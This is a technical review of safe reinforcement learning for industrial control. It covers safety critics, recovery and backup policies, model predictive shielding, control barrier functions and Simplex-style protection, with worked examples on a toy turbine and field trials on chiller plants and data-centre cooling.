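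García and Fernández limit this danger by keeping the random changes small, which may be easier in a real plant than in BurnSim with its fixed steps. They acknowledge that Euclidean distance is a poor measure for many problems, and they chose tasks on which others had used it successfully. In BurnSim, fuel runs from 0 to 1 while humming can exceed 10, so an engineer would have to rescale the variables for the distance to be useful.

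The probability critic has the opposite weakness. If the data contain no failures, $c$ is 0 in every record, and the solution to the critic's equation is 0 everywhere. The critic then rates every action as perfectly safe, including untried ones.

### Recovery RL and its supply of failures

Thananjeyan and colleagues deal with this by supplying examples of failure before the robot starts to learn its task. These offline data can come from people deliberately demonstrating violations under controlled conditions, or from the robot's own failures during other tasks. They don't have to show the task being done successfully. The program uses them to train the critic and a first version of the recovery policy, which is trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the critic's score. Both continue to learn once the task policy starts exploring.

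Most earlier methods put safety into the task policy's own training. They might subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, or use a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the size of the penalty until violations fall to a permitted level. Srinivasan and colleagues had already trained a safety critic, but used it in this way, to steer the learning of the task policy. In Recovery RL, the task policy pursues only the reward, and the separate recovery policy handles safety. (The program does tell the task policy that its own proposed action was carried out even when the recovery policy acted instead, so that it learns what proposing a rejected action leads to.)

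The group compared Recovery RL with five methods that train a single policy for both task success and safety. The tests covered six simulated domains, including steering through a maze by camera image and pulling a red block out from among other blocks without toppling them. They also included an image-based obstacle-avoidance task on a physical da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. The group scored each method by its task successes relative to its safety violations. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot.

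These are large gains, but the ratio of successes to violations best suits robots that can keep learning after a violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe a robot that knocks over a milk carton while fetching it from a fridge. Somebody has to clean up, and then learning continues. A method that halves the violations for the same number of successes is clearly worth having there, but an operator whose first violation destroys a turbine needs to know the number of violations itself.

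Collecting offline data that include failures is the harder obstacle, because plant operators will not wreck turbines to train a critic, whereas a robot can be made to bump into a wall. It would be more practical to set the failure limit well below actual damage, at an alarm level that the plant occasionally crosses, so that the records contain some examples labelled as failures. The critic would then estimate the probability of an alarm, and engineers would have to judge how much margin the alarm level leaves before damage occurs.

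### Checking faster and over a fixed horizon

Recovery RL checks an action once, before the robot starts it, but conditions can change during a long action. *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) therefore moves the critic into the fast control loop. The task policy chooses a larger movement, a conventional controller breaks it into small ones, and the critic scores each small movement before the robot makes it. If a score exceeds the threshold, the program interrupts the movement and calls the recovery policy. In the paper's navigation task, a 3-unit movement consists of 0.2-unit steps, so the critic checks it up to 15 times instead of once.

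Moving the critic required changes to its training data. A critic trained mostly on large movements scores small ones inaccurately, so Zhang and colleagues shrank a quarter of the sampled movements to the size of a small step. For navigation, they collected 100,000 transitions, of which 5,000 were violations. They discarded safe transitions until violations made up at least 5%, because with fewer the critic had too few examples to learn from. Collecting 5,000 violations is easy in a simulated 2D plane with rectangular obstacles, but it is hard to imagine doing so in a real process plant.

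In their second task, a robot arm with seven joints had to push a peg 30 mm across through a maze channel 50 mm wide with four turns, guided by force and without a camera. Zhang and colleagues trained the system in simulation, then moved it to a real arm. In their simulated comparisons, Bresa had significantly fewer violations than the same method with the check in the slower decision loop. This suggests that in a plant, a critic that scores a new setpoint every few minutes may miss trouble that develops while the lower-level controllers are moving towards that setpoint.

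*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) replaces the discount with a fixed horizon. The critic predicts whether the system will survive the next $H$ steps. Its training labels come from recorded runs, and a label is 1 if no failure followed within $H$ steps and 0 if one did. This horizon is easier to compare with the plant's recovery time than a combination of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ is. In the paper's experiments, critics with longer horizons caught more of the slowly developing failures, but they were harder to train and could make the filter too cautious when conditions changed.

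The critic can also forget what it has learned about failures. As the task policy improves, failures become rare, so a critic that trains on recent data sees almost nothing but safe examples. The program therefore stores failures separately and draws a fixed share of every training batch from them. Several critics score each state, and the filter uses an average of the more pessimistic scores. The method was tested only in simulation, on a four-legged robot that faced flat and uneven ground, pushes, and noise in its actions. The robot had fewer catastrophic failures with this method than with ordinary training on varied conditions or with an existing learned safety filter. The method has no recovery policy because the filter corrects the proposed action instead.

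### Guarantees from probabilistic safe sets

Recovery RL has no proof that it keeps the risk within the chosen limit. Goodall and Belardinelli aim to provide one for a very similar method, which also learns a task policy and a backup policy side by side but trains the backup policy to minimise the undiscounted probability of failure. It does this with *eventual discounting*, which counts every failure equally, however late it occurs. A distant failure therefore can't be discounted below the threshold, the way it is with $\gamma=0.7$ in BurnSim.

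Goodall and Belardinelli handle long runs by giving the whole run a risk budget $\varepsilon$ and dividing it among the steps. For a run of 1,000 steps with a budget of 1%, the filter accepts an action only if the probability of subsequent failure under the backup policy is below 1 in 100,000. If the initial state is safe enough and the filter can check this condition correctly, the whole run provably stays within its budget. However, a critic trained on a few thousand records could hardly estimate such a small probability accurately enough for this check.

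They offer three versions for different amounts of prior knowledge. The first requires the plant's exact transition probabilities. The second estimates these probabilities from data and uses them to calculate the risk over a limited number of steps, with a statistical guarantee. The third learns the critic directly, with a guarantee that its estimates converge to the right values. Eventual convergence does little to protect a real plant early in learning, when it would need protection most.

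The method also covers safety rules about the order of events. For example, a furnace might need a purge with fresh air before every ignition. Temperature and pressure alone don't show whether the purge took place, so the program adds a small automaton to track it and treats the automaton's condition as part of the state.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the three versions on small benchmark problems with finitely many states. The results agreed with the theory, while comparable methods couldn't reliably stay within the safety limits and still perform well. For larger problems, they built a version on DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment. This version had fewer violations than similar methods, but its guarantee depends on the learned model being well calibrated. All of these tests were simulations.

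### Switching on uncertainty as well as risk

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) combines the probability critic with the idea of unfamiliarity. Its critic returns an estimated risk and a measure of how much evidence supports that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high or there is too little evidence. An action with an estimated risk of 2% can therefore still fail the check if the critic was trained on few similar examples.

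The network outputs four numbers for each state and action: a mean $m$, from which the program computes the risk, and three others, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe how uncertain that mean is. The uncertainty is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

where $\nu$ stands for the amount of evidence. Ten times the evidence, with the other two numbers unchanged, means a tenth of the uncertainty. During training, the program penalises the network for claiming strong evidence when its prediction is far off. Whether the resulting figure is reliable in states far from the data is another matter, because the same network produces it.

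Shithil and Liu prefer this to an ensemble, in which several networks make separate predictions and their disagreement indicates the uncertainty. An ensemble takes longer to compute. A robot in contact with an object has little time, but many process plants could tolerate the delay.

They also train the recovery policy differently from Recovery RL. The policy has to act close to failure, where trial and error does the most harm, so they train it offline on demonstrations in which a person steers the robot by remote control from near-failure states back to safer ones. It learns to choose actions with low predicted risk while staying close to what the person did. Plant operators could presumably supply similar data from records of upsets they brought under control, although serious upsets are rare and seldom happen the same way twice.

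Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated manipulation tasks and on a real Franka robot arm that learned to insert a USB plug. On the real robot, human annotations, forbidden zones or sensors for excessive force can mark an event as unsafe. SEVI had the fewest unsafe events of the methods compared, and 13.4% to 57.1% fewer than recovery-based methods that switch to the recovery policy based on risk alone. Shithil and Liu say the method doesn't guarantee zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy are learned from limited data.

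### Two chiller plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented trial of a learned safety function on operating plant equipment. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, ran a learned controller on the chiller plants of a university and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. A chiller plant cools the water that carries heat out of the buildings. Its basic controller uses hand-written rules to decide which machines run and at what setpoints. To reduce energy use, the learned controller replaced these rules with its own recommendations for 12 values every five minutes, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps.

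The team had no simulator that was accurate enough, so they had to rely entirely on plant data. They also had to turn the facility managers' knowledge into explicit limits, which took many discussions because the managers had never had to write it down that way. The result was 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on the sensor readings. The program can enforce the action constraints exactly because it chooses the actions, but the sensor constraints depend on what the plant does next, so they require a safety function.

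For each of the 24 sensor constraints, ten neural networks predict the highest reading over the next 15 minutes, or the lowest if the limit is a minimum. The networks have the same structure but start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so they disagree most where data are scarce. For an upper limit $u$, an action passes if

$$\mu(s,a)+\alpha\,\sigma(s,a)\le u$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the ten predictions and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The team set $\alpha$ to 1. With a limit of 45 °F and a mean prediction of 44.2 °F, for example, an action would pass if the standard deviation were 0.5 °F but fail if it were 1 °F.

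This method resembles the minimum-reward function more than a safety critic. The networks learn to predict the worst reading that followed an action in the records, and they can do so even if no failure occurred. The team avoided a recursive equation partly because highest and lowest values are awkward to learn that way. But a minimum-reward sample covers the whole return to safety under the backup policy, whereas these predictions stop after 15 minutes and assume that later actions will resemble those in the data.

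Because the horizon was fixed, the engineers had to write rules by hand for how many chillers to run, while the networks made the other decisions. A chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the controller has to predict whether the remaining chillers can meet the cooling demand for that long.

At each step the program generates up to 100,000 actions that satisfy the action constraints, discards those that fail the sensor check, and normally chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for uncertainty. One time in twenty it explores, favouring promising but uncertain actions. Exploratory actions have to pass the same check. The basic controller takes over if no action passes or if a reading breaks its limit by more than a tolerable amount. Staff could also switch the learned controller off at any time, and the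 building management system ran its own safety checks.

Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and the basic controller alternated daily, and the team compared their energy use at similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, excluding the two hours after each changeover. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned the basic controllers beforehand, so the comparison was probably fairly demanding.

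In the trial for which the team reports constraint results, the learned controller stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the existing basic controller. Some limits were too tight for either controller to meet, and the team and Trane relaxed them. The learned controller's performance is encouraging, but these limits allowed small violations and mostly protected comfort and normal operation. We can infer little from the trials about how the method would handle a limit that it must never cross.

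### When the model ignores the actions

An early failure in the project produced the most useful finding for other plants. The team began with almost a year of data from the basic controller as a record of expert operation. The controller's rules always did the same thing in the same conditions, and many of the 12 values hardly changed. The networks therefore learned to predict energy use and sensor readings from the plant's state alone, without using the actions. Their prediction errors were still low, because the state was enough to predict the results in those records.

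A safety function with this fault gives every action in a state the same score, so it can't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. The usual test of accuracy on held-out data doesn't reveal the fault. The team found it by changing one action at a time and checking whether the predictions changed as engineers expected. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The team collected a few dozen such relationships, generated tests from them, and used the combined result as the main criterion for releasing a new model.

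They then gave each group of predictions only the inputs that mattered for it, and reduced the 176 available measurements to 50. This sometimes increased the average prediction error, which they accepted in exchange for a model that responded correctly to actions. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The team therefore discarded the basic controller's data, about ten times as much as the learned controller had produced, and trained only on the more varied data. With a single plant and no time for separate trials, they couldn't measure how much each change contributed.

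Learning a safety function from existing records before exploration begins may be difficult. The records of a well-run plant contain few failures and little variety in the actions, so they may not be enough to train a probability critic or predict sensor values. The learning controller has to try different actions to produce useful data, but it needs the safety function to try them safely. The chiller team could collect this data without a learned safety function because mistakes did little harm and a working basic controller was ready to take over.

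Another episode shows both the benefit and the danger of learning from plant data. A temperature sensor in a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which saved energy and still kept the supply water at 45 °F. But if a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water at 47 °F, at least until the networks had learned from new data. Luo and colleagues did see sensor readings jump after a recalibration, and they retrained the networks every day.

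### After the chiller trials

No wider rollout of this controller appears to have been published. Rawat (2026) reviews reinforcement learning in real operations in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, and classes this work as two live field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". He adds that the learner only adjusts the targets of controllers that the operators already trust. Rawat doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed large-scale example, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one that controls cooling there. He would first want a public primary source showing that the data centres use reinforcement learning and not predictive control.

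## Computing the safe region from a model and a backup manoeuvre

A program with a good model of the plant can check whether an action is safe without records of failures. It can simulate the action followed by the backup policy, and accept the action only if the simulated plant returns to safety without breaking a limit.

Computing the safe region has advantages over learning the risk. A heat balance, for example, holds in an overheated hall just as it does in a cool one, so the model can predict failures that the plant has never had. The check protects the plant from the first training step onward, and it works for any task policy, even one that acts at random. If engineers improve the backup policy, they can simulate the new one straight away instead of collecting new samples. These advantages depend on having an accurate enough model, which the chiller team did not have.

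The later Siemens patent also simulates actions in advance, but without a backup policy it is hard to know how far ahead to simulate. With a backup policy, the simulation can stop once the plant reaches a region where that policy can keep it indefinitely.

### The recoverable set and its final region

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review three methods that work this way, all of which start from the recoverable set. Let $\mathcal C$ be the set of states within all the plant's limits, and $\mathcal S_0$ a smaller region inside it. The backup policy $\pi_b$ has $N$ steps to get there, and $x_k$ is the state after $k$ of them. For a plant that moves in steps, the recoverable set is

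$$\mathcal R=\{x_0:\ x_0,x_1,\dots,x_N\in\mathcal C\ \text{ and }\ x_N\in\mathcal S_0\}$$

The final region $\mathcal S_0$ must be *invariant* under the backup policy, meaning that a plant inside it stays inside for as long as the backup policy controls it. Otherwise the simulation would show only that the plant stays within its limits for $N$ steps, and it might break one on the next step.

Engineers have to prove invariance only for this small region. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction, which starts from a stationary point and a simple feedback controller that steers the plant back to it after small deviations. The controller steadily reduces a quadratic measure of the distance from that point, called a Lyapunov function, so the plant can't leave a region where this measure is below a fixed value. In a process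 plant, the obvious starting point would be steady operation under the basic controller.

BurnSim, the simplified turbine, has such a region under its hand-written backup policy, which eventually alternates between fuel levels of 0.40 and 0.45. The region consists of all states at these two levels with humming of at most 6. Each step multiplies the humming by 0.8 or 0.9 until it reaches its minimum, so the turbine stays in the region. The reward there never falls below about −0.76, which is above the fatal threshold of −1.

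The recoverable set is usually smaller than the largest possible safe set, because it contains only the states from which one particular backup policy can recover. The largest set contains every state from which some policy can avoid damage for ever, that is, every state that isn't supercritical. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute this set on a grid, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, three variables need a million points and ten need $10^{20}$. The recoverable set doesn't need a grid, because the program can check whether the plant's next state belongs to it by simulating the backup policy from that state.

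### Why checking one action at a time is enough

Before each step, the filter simulates the task policy's action followed by $N$ steps of the backup policy. It then applies a rule of the same form as Recovery RL's, with a simulation in place of the safety critic's score:

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if the next state would be in } \mathcal R\\[2pt] \pi_b(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

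This looks only one task action ahead, yet it keeps the plant safe for ever. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the plant starts in $\mathcal R$, so the backup policy can bring it into $\mathcal S_0$ within $N$ steps.
2. If the task action passes the check, the next state is in $\mathcal R$, because that is the condition for passing.
3. If the action fails, the plant takes the first step of the backup run instead. The $N-1$ steps that remain stay within the limits and end in $\mathcal S_0$. The backup policy can then hold the plant in $\mathcal S_0$ for one more step, which makes $N$ steps again. So the next state is in $\mathcal R$ in this case too.
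4. The plant is therefore in $\mathcal R$ after every step, and every state in $\mathcal R$ is within the limits.

Control theorists call this a recursive argument. It makes no assumption about the task policy, but it makes several about everything else:

- The model predicts correctly what the task action and the backup policy will do.
- The program knows the plant's true state at every check, including any variable that has no sensor.
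- Disturbances have a known bound, and the simulated run stays safe for every disturbance within it. (The model in the review by Kim and colleagues has no disturbances at all.)
- The backup policy really does keep the plant in $\mathcal S_0$.
- The plant starts in $\mathcal R$, much as Hans and colleagues require exploration to start in a safe state.

A filter that checks the state only at fixed intervals can miss the plant crossing a limit between checks, unless the intervals are short or the limits include a margin. Robust versions of these methods add further margins for errors in the model.

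### Model predictive shielding on BurnSim

The accept-or-replace rule is *model predictive shielding*, which Osbert Bastani proposed for reinforcement learning. Suppose the turbine has climbed directly from zero to a fuel level of 0.80, with humming of 0.58, and the learner proposes "increase". The shield simulates this run:

| Step | Controller | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | task policy | 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.86 |
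| 2 | backup | 0.80 | 1.57 | 2.48 |
| 3 | backup | 0.75 | 2.35 | 2.06 |
| 4 | backup | 0.70 | 3.29 | 1.56 |
| 5 | backup | 0.65 | 4.28 | 1.00 |
| 6 | backup | 0.60 | 5.14 | 0.43 |
| 7 | backup | 0.55 | 5.65 | −0.02 |
| 8 | backup | 0.50 | 5.65 | −0.23 |
| 9 | backup | 0.45 | 5.09 | −0.19 |

The reward stays above −1 throughout, and the last state is in the final region, so the shield accepts the action. Hans and colleagues' program would store the lowest reward, −0.23, as a minimum-reward sample, but it has to drive the turbine to that state to measure that reward.

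At 0.85 the learner proposes "increase" again. This time the simulated run is fatal, so the shield cuts the fuel instead. It then replaces every proposal except "decrease" until the fuel is down to 0.60 and the humming is 5.14, at which point it also allows "keep".

The backup policy needs eight steps to reach the final region in this example. With only seven, the simulation would have ended at half fuel, outside the region, and the shield would have rejected a safe action. A short horizon therefore makes the shield too cautious. This is safer than a plain forecast without a backup policy, which approves dangerous actions if it stops too early. A smaller final region can also take longer to reach. If it allowed humming of at most 1, the backup policy would need 18 steps.

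### Gatekeeper and the latest safe switch

Model predictive shielding considers only one moment for the switch, immediately after the next action. This can be needlessly strict when the task policy itself is about to steer the plant out of trouble. *Gatekeeper*, by Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, also simulates the task policy followed by the backup policy, but it tries many switching times. It chooses the latest one that works:

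$$T_S^*=\max\{T_S\in\{0,\Delta t,2\Delta t,\dots,T_H\}:\ \text{the simulated run is safe and ends in }\mathcal S_0\}$$

$T_S$ is the time for which the task policy stays in control, $\Delta t$ is the interval between checks and $T_H$ is the longest time considered. If $T_S^*$ is greater than zero, the task policy continues. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

In BurnSim, the two methods can differ with the slower backup policy, which cuts fuel only on every second step. Suppose the turbine is at 0.75 with humming of 0.36, and the task policy plans one "increase" followed by "decrease" at every later step. If the backup policy took over straight after the "increase", the reward would eventually drop to −1.18, so model predictive shielding rejects the action. If it took over one step later, after the first "decrease", the lowest reward would be 0.03, so gatekeeper lets the task policy go ahead.

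Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the task action in every state where model predictive shielding does, because the switching times that gatekeeper tests include the only one that the shield tests. Gatekeeper also interfered least in their simulations of a robot in a corridor and a car on a motorway. (Panagou is an author of both the method and the review.) Gatekeeper takes longer to run, an average of about 11 milliseconds per decision in the corridor against 1.3 for the shield, but a computer can test the switching times in parallel and remove the difference. Both methods are fast enough for a chiller plant that makes a decision every five minutes.

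Gatekeeper might be harder to use than model predictive shielding when the learner is still exploring. After the "increase" in the BurnSim example, the turbine is at 0.80, where the slow backup policy can no longer save it. Only the planned "decrease" can, so the learner must not try anything else. Gatekeeper therefore needs the task policy's actions in advance and has to hold the policy to them until the backup policy can save the plant again. Model predictive shielding lets the learner propose any action at every step.

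### Backup control barrier functions

Many plant actions, such as valve positions and airflows, are continuous, so a filter can look for the acceptable action closest to the one the task policy proposed, rather than choosing only between the task action and the backup action.

One way to do this uses a *control barrier function*, a number $h(x)$ that is zero or positive as long as the plant is safe. The filter allows $h$ to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

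$$\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The hard part is finding an $h$ for which some available action always satisfies this condition. The distance to a wall does not work for a cart with weak brakes, because the cart may be unable to stop in time even when it is some distance from the wall.

*Backup control barrier functions* build a suitable $h$ from the simulated backup run. Let $\phi(\tau,x)$ be the state that the backup policy reaches from $x$ after time $\tau$, let $h$ be the margin to the plant's limits, and let $h_0$ be the margin inside the final region. The new function is

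$$h_b(x)=\min\left\{\min_{0\le\tau\le T}h(\phi(\tau,x)),\ h_0(\phi(T,x))\right\}$$

This is the lowest margin along the backup run. It is closely related to the minimum-reward function and the max-min Bellman equation, except that the program computes it from a model. It is zero or positive exactly when $x$ is in the recoverable set.

The filter then solves a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared distance under linear conditions:

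$$u^*=\arg\min_u\|u-u_{\text{task}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{d}{dt}h(\phi(\tau,x))\ge-\alpha\big(h(\phi(\tau,x))\big)\ \text{ for } 0\le\tau\le T$$

A similar condition applies to $h_0$ at the end of the run. In practice, the quadratic program imposes these conditions at a finite number of times $\tau$. The conditions are linear in $u$ if the action enters the plant's equations linearly. Van Wijk and colleagues note that, with a suitable $\alpha$, the program always has a solution when the state is inside the recoverable set, because the backup policy's own action satisfies the conditions. The backup run is used only to set the conditions, so the plant never has to carry out that action unchanged.

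Van Wijk and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple cart whose acceleration $u$ can be anything from −1 to 1. The task policy accelerates towards a wall at full power, $u=1$, and the backup policy brakes fully, $u=-1$. Suppose the cart is 2 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. With $\alpha(h)=h$ and a horizon of 2 seconds, the condition at time $\tau$ of the braking run works out as

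$$1-\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{2}-u\tau\ge 0$$

It is tightest at $\tau\approx1.41$, where it allows $u$ up to 0.41. The filter therefore reduces the acceleration from 1 to 0.41. As the cart approaches the last point from which it can stop, the highest permitted acceleration falls to −1. A model predictive shield with short intervals would allow full power for longer and then brake hard.

The quadratic program requires more computation than a plain simulation. Finding how the current action affects the rest of the backup run requires calculating how each state variable along the run depends on the current value of each one. For $n$ state variables, this means integrating $n+n^2$ differential equations at every decision, which is 6 for the cart, 110 for ten variables and 2,550 for fifty. Van Wijk and colleagues consider this too much computation for some aircraft computers, and add that certification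 rules may not allow a large quadratic program to be solved during operation.

They propose mixing the two actions instead, $u=(1-\mu)u_{\text{task}}+\mu u_{\text{backup}}$, with the smallest $\mu$ between 0 and 1 that satisfies the same conditions. A formula gives $\mu$ directly, so no solver is needed. For the cart above, $\mu$ is about 0.29 and the resulting acceleration is again 0.41. An earlier method set $\mu$ with a hand-tuned function, and in simulation the cart began to oscillate at the edge of the safe region as the two controllers worked against each other.

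### Searching for a new backup at every step

All three methods depend on a fixed backup policy, and a poor one shrinks the recoverable set. Wabersich and Zeilinger's *predictive safety filter* has no such policy outside the final region. At each step it computes a complete sequence of actions that leads the plant to safety, in much the same way as model predictive control:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-u_{\text{task}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\ \ x_k\in\mathcal C,\ \ x_N\in\mathcal S_0$$

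Only the first action has to be close to the one the task policy proposed. The others can be any actions that bring the plant safely into the final region. The plant carries out the first action, and the filter computes a new sequence at the next step. If it finds none, the rest of the previous sequence still leads into the final region, where a known controller takes over. This is the same recursive argument as before, with a stored plan in place of the backup policy.

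With the slow backup policy in BurnSim, the shield rejects an "increase" at a fuel level of 0.75. A predictive filter would accept it, because it searches for a backup plan itself and would find that cutting fuel at every step saves the turbine. However, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every decision, and for a nonlinear plant it may not find a solution even when one exists. Plants that already use model predictive control presumably have the model and much of the software the filter needs.

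*Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that also searches for a backup during operation, but needs only bounds on the plant's dynamics instead of an exact model. It simulates intervals instead of single values and accepts a backup only if the whole interval stays clear of danger.

In BurnSim, the width of those bounds can decide whether an action passes the filter. Suppose the engineers know the growth of the humming only to within 5% at each step. For the "increase" from 0.80 that the shield accepted above, the errors accumulate over eight steps. By the time the simulated fuel is down to half, the humming could be anywhere between 3.7 and 8.3. At the upper end the turbine is already broken, so the filter has to reject the action. With an uncertainty of 2% per step, the lowest possible reward is about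 −0.70, and the action passes. An interval method accounts for what the engineers don't know, but the intervals can soon become so wide that no action passes, especially on a plant that takes many steps to recover.

### A thermal model for data-centre cooling

In *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) tested a model-based filter called Safari on simulated data centres. Every 15 minutes, a learned controller chooses the temperature and flow rate of the air from the cooling units. The aim is to save power while keeping the air in the server hall at or below 32 °C.

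The first learner tested had no protection except a penalty for overheating. Over 50 days of training it exceeded the temperature limit more than 1,000 times, sometimes by more than 15 °C, even though its target was 11 °C below the limit.

Safari predicts the hall temperature $T$ with a heat balance:

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{m}{\rho V}\,(T_{\text{in}}-T)+\frac{Q}{cV}$$

The first term is the cooling effect of the supply air, with flow rate $m$ and temperature $T_{\text{in}}$, and the second is the heat $Q$ from the servers. $V$ is the hall's volume and $\rho$ the density of air. The engineers fit the remaining constant $c$ to the plant's records. If the predicted temperature is above the limit, the program searches for the smallest change to the action that brings the temperature back within the limit. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) had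 already used a smallest correction, but with a linear model, and temperature doesn't depend linearly on airflow.

The heat balance avoids the problem that held up the chiller team, whose records from the basic controller varied too little. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on similar records, and its predictions were poor in the unsafe states that matter most. The network became accurate only with data from random actions, including unsafe ones. The heat balance, fitted to ordinary records, had an average error below 0.9 °C across safe and unsafe states.

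Before training in the simulated plant, the learner also imitates the conventional controller's recorded actions. In a separate test without the filter, this shortened the time to reach good performance from about 400 days to about 50.

In a 50-day run with a simple daily pattern of server load, Safari broke the limit five times. The linear correction did so hundreds of times, and so did a filter that switched to maximum cooling only after the hall had overheated. Wang and colleagues then used a load record from a real data centre with 4,000 servers, where the load can change within a control period. One version of Safari assumes a constant load over the next 15 minutes, and another assumes the fastest rise in the records:

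| Controller | Total power | Violations | Median excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.69 kW | not reported | not reported |
| Learner with penalty only | 79.48 kW | 3,446 | 4.46 °C |
| Safari, constant load | 81.27 kW | 42 | 0.65 °C |
| Safari, fastest recorded rise | 82.22 kW | 18 | 0.34 °C |

The most cautious version therefore used about 26% less power than the conventional controller. Compared with the unprotected learner, it used about 3% more power and had 99% fewer violations.

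These figures probably make the method look better than it is. The conventional controller adjusted only the temperature of the supply air, while the learner could also change the flow rate. Savings were much smaller in the chiller trials, where the comparison was with carefully tuned controllers on real equipment. More importantly for safety, the simulator computes the hall temperature from the same kind of heat balance as the filter, so the filter's model already had the right form. It would fit a real hall with hot corners and leaking air ducts less well.

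Wang and colleagues address uneven temperatures in a further test, using a detailed airflow simulation of a hall with 299 servers. With almost 400,000 cells, the simulation is too slow to run for every decision, so they approximate its results with a weighted sum of five typical temperature patterns. With the more accurate of two such approximations, Safari kept almost entirely within its limit and saved about 14% compared with a PID controller. The patterns, too, came from the simulation used for the test.

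Safari has no backup policy or final region and looks only one control period ahead, so the recursive argument doesn't apply to it. This may be acceptable in a data hall, where stronger cooling usually takes effect within 15 minutes, but it wouldn't be in BurnSim. Wang and colleagues don't claim that Safari eliminates violations. To eliminate them, they suggest adding a standby cooling unit that blows cold air directly into the hot zone when the temperature gets close to the limit.

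### Ten state variables, and perhaps more

Hand-designed backup policies often recover from only a small part of the states that a better policy could handle. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) therefore learns the backup policy in simulation. The policy earns a reward of 1 when it first reaches the final region and nothing if it breaks a limit beforehand. Because of discounting, an arrival after $k$ steps is worth $\beta^k$, with $\beta$ below 1, so the policy learns to arrive safely and, if possible, quickly.

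Recovery RL also learns its backup policy, but a mistake by that policy can damage the plant. Here the filter simulates the learned policy before relying on it. If the policy performs badly in some state during the simulation, the filter doesn't count that state as recoverable. Engineers need to prove safety only for the final region and the simple controller that acts inside it.

In a second phase, Yun and colleagues trained the task policy with a backup control barrier function as its last layer, so that the policy learned with the corrections in place. They tested the method on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs and 10,000 test episodes for each. They designed both tasks so that the path the policy had to follow left the safe region.

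The first task was to steer a vehicle with three state variables along a lane. The learned backup policy could recover from about 40% more of the state space than a hand-designed one. With a longer horizon, the states it could recover from covered 98% of the largest possible safe set in the cross-section examined. In the second task, a quadrotor with ten state variables flew a vertical loop whose top lay half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. The share of task-relevant states from which the backup policy could recover rose from 60% to 84%.

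The method had no violations in either task. When Yun and colleagues removed the last layer from a trained quadrotor policy, none of its flights was safe. Model predictive shielding also had no violations with the quadrotor, but with the vehicle it broke the limits in 2.2% of episodes, by up to 0.67 metres. They do not identify a single cause and mention only that the shield ran at discrete intervals. A proof covers an idealised filter, and the program running on the plant may differ from it.

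Training the quadrotor's two policies took about 13 hours on a single graphics processor, and each decision afterwards took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two walls raised the number of conditions in the quadratic program from 110 to 312 but increased the time per decision by only about a third. The number of conditions grows in proportion to the length of the backup run. The most computationally demanding part of the simulation grows with the cube of the number of state variables, whereas a grid grows exponentially.

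By that rule, a plant with 50 state variables would need about 125 times as much computation for this part as the quadrotor. Even if the whole decision took 125 times as long, it would take less than a tenth of a second, which is usually fast enough for a process plant. Obtaining the model is likely to be harder. The guarantees of Yun and colleagues require either known equations without randomness or a simulator that can also calculate how its results change with the action. They have not yet tested the method on hardware, and they leave uncertain dynamics to future work.

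## Keeping hand-built protection outside the learner

A filter that simulates the plant before every action is a complicated program, and an error in it can let a dangerous action through. The third view is that protection should be simple enough to check completely and unconnected to the learner.

For example, the learner cannot switch off a trip that closes a fuel valve at a set temperature if the trip has its own sensor and wiring. A technician can test the trip by feeding its sensor a false signal and watching the valve close. The result still holds after the learner is retrained, because the trip has not changed. A learned safety function would need retesting after every update, and the chiller team retrained its networks daily. The trip also needs no examples of failure, and engineers can set it without a complete model of the plant if they leave enough margin.

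### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha set out the general form of this idea in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but may contain errors, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a rule for switching between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, writes that the system combines the safety of the simple controller with the features of the complex one. Part of the original purpose was to let operators add new software to industrial and defence systems that had to keep running.

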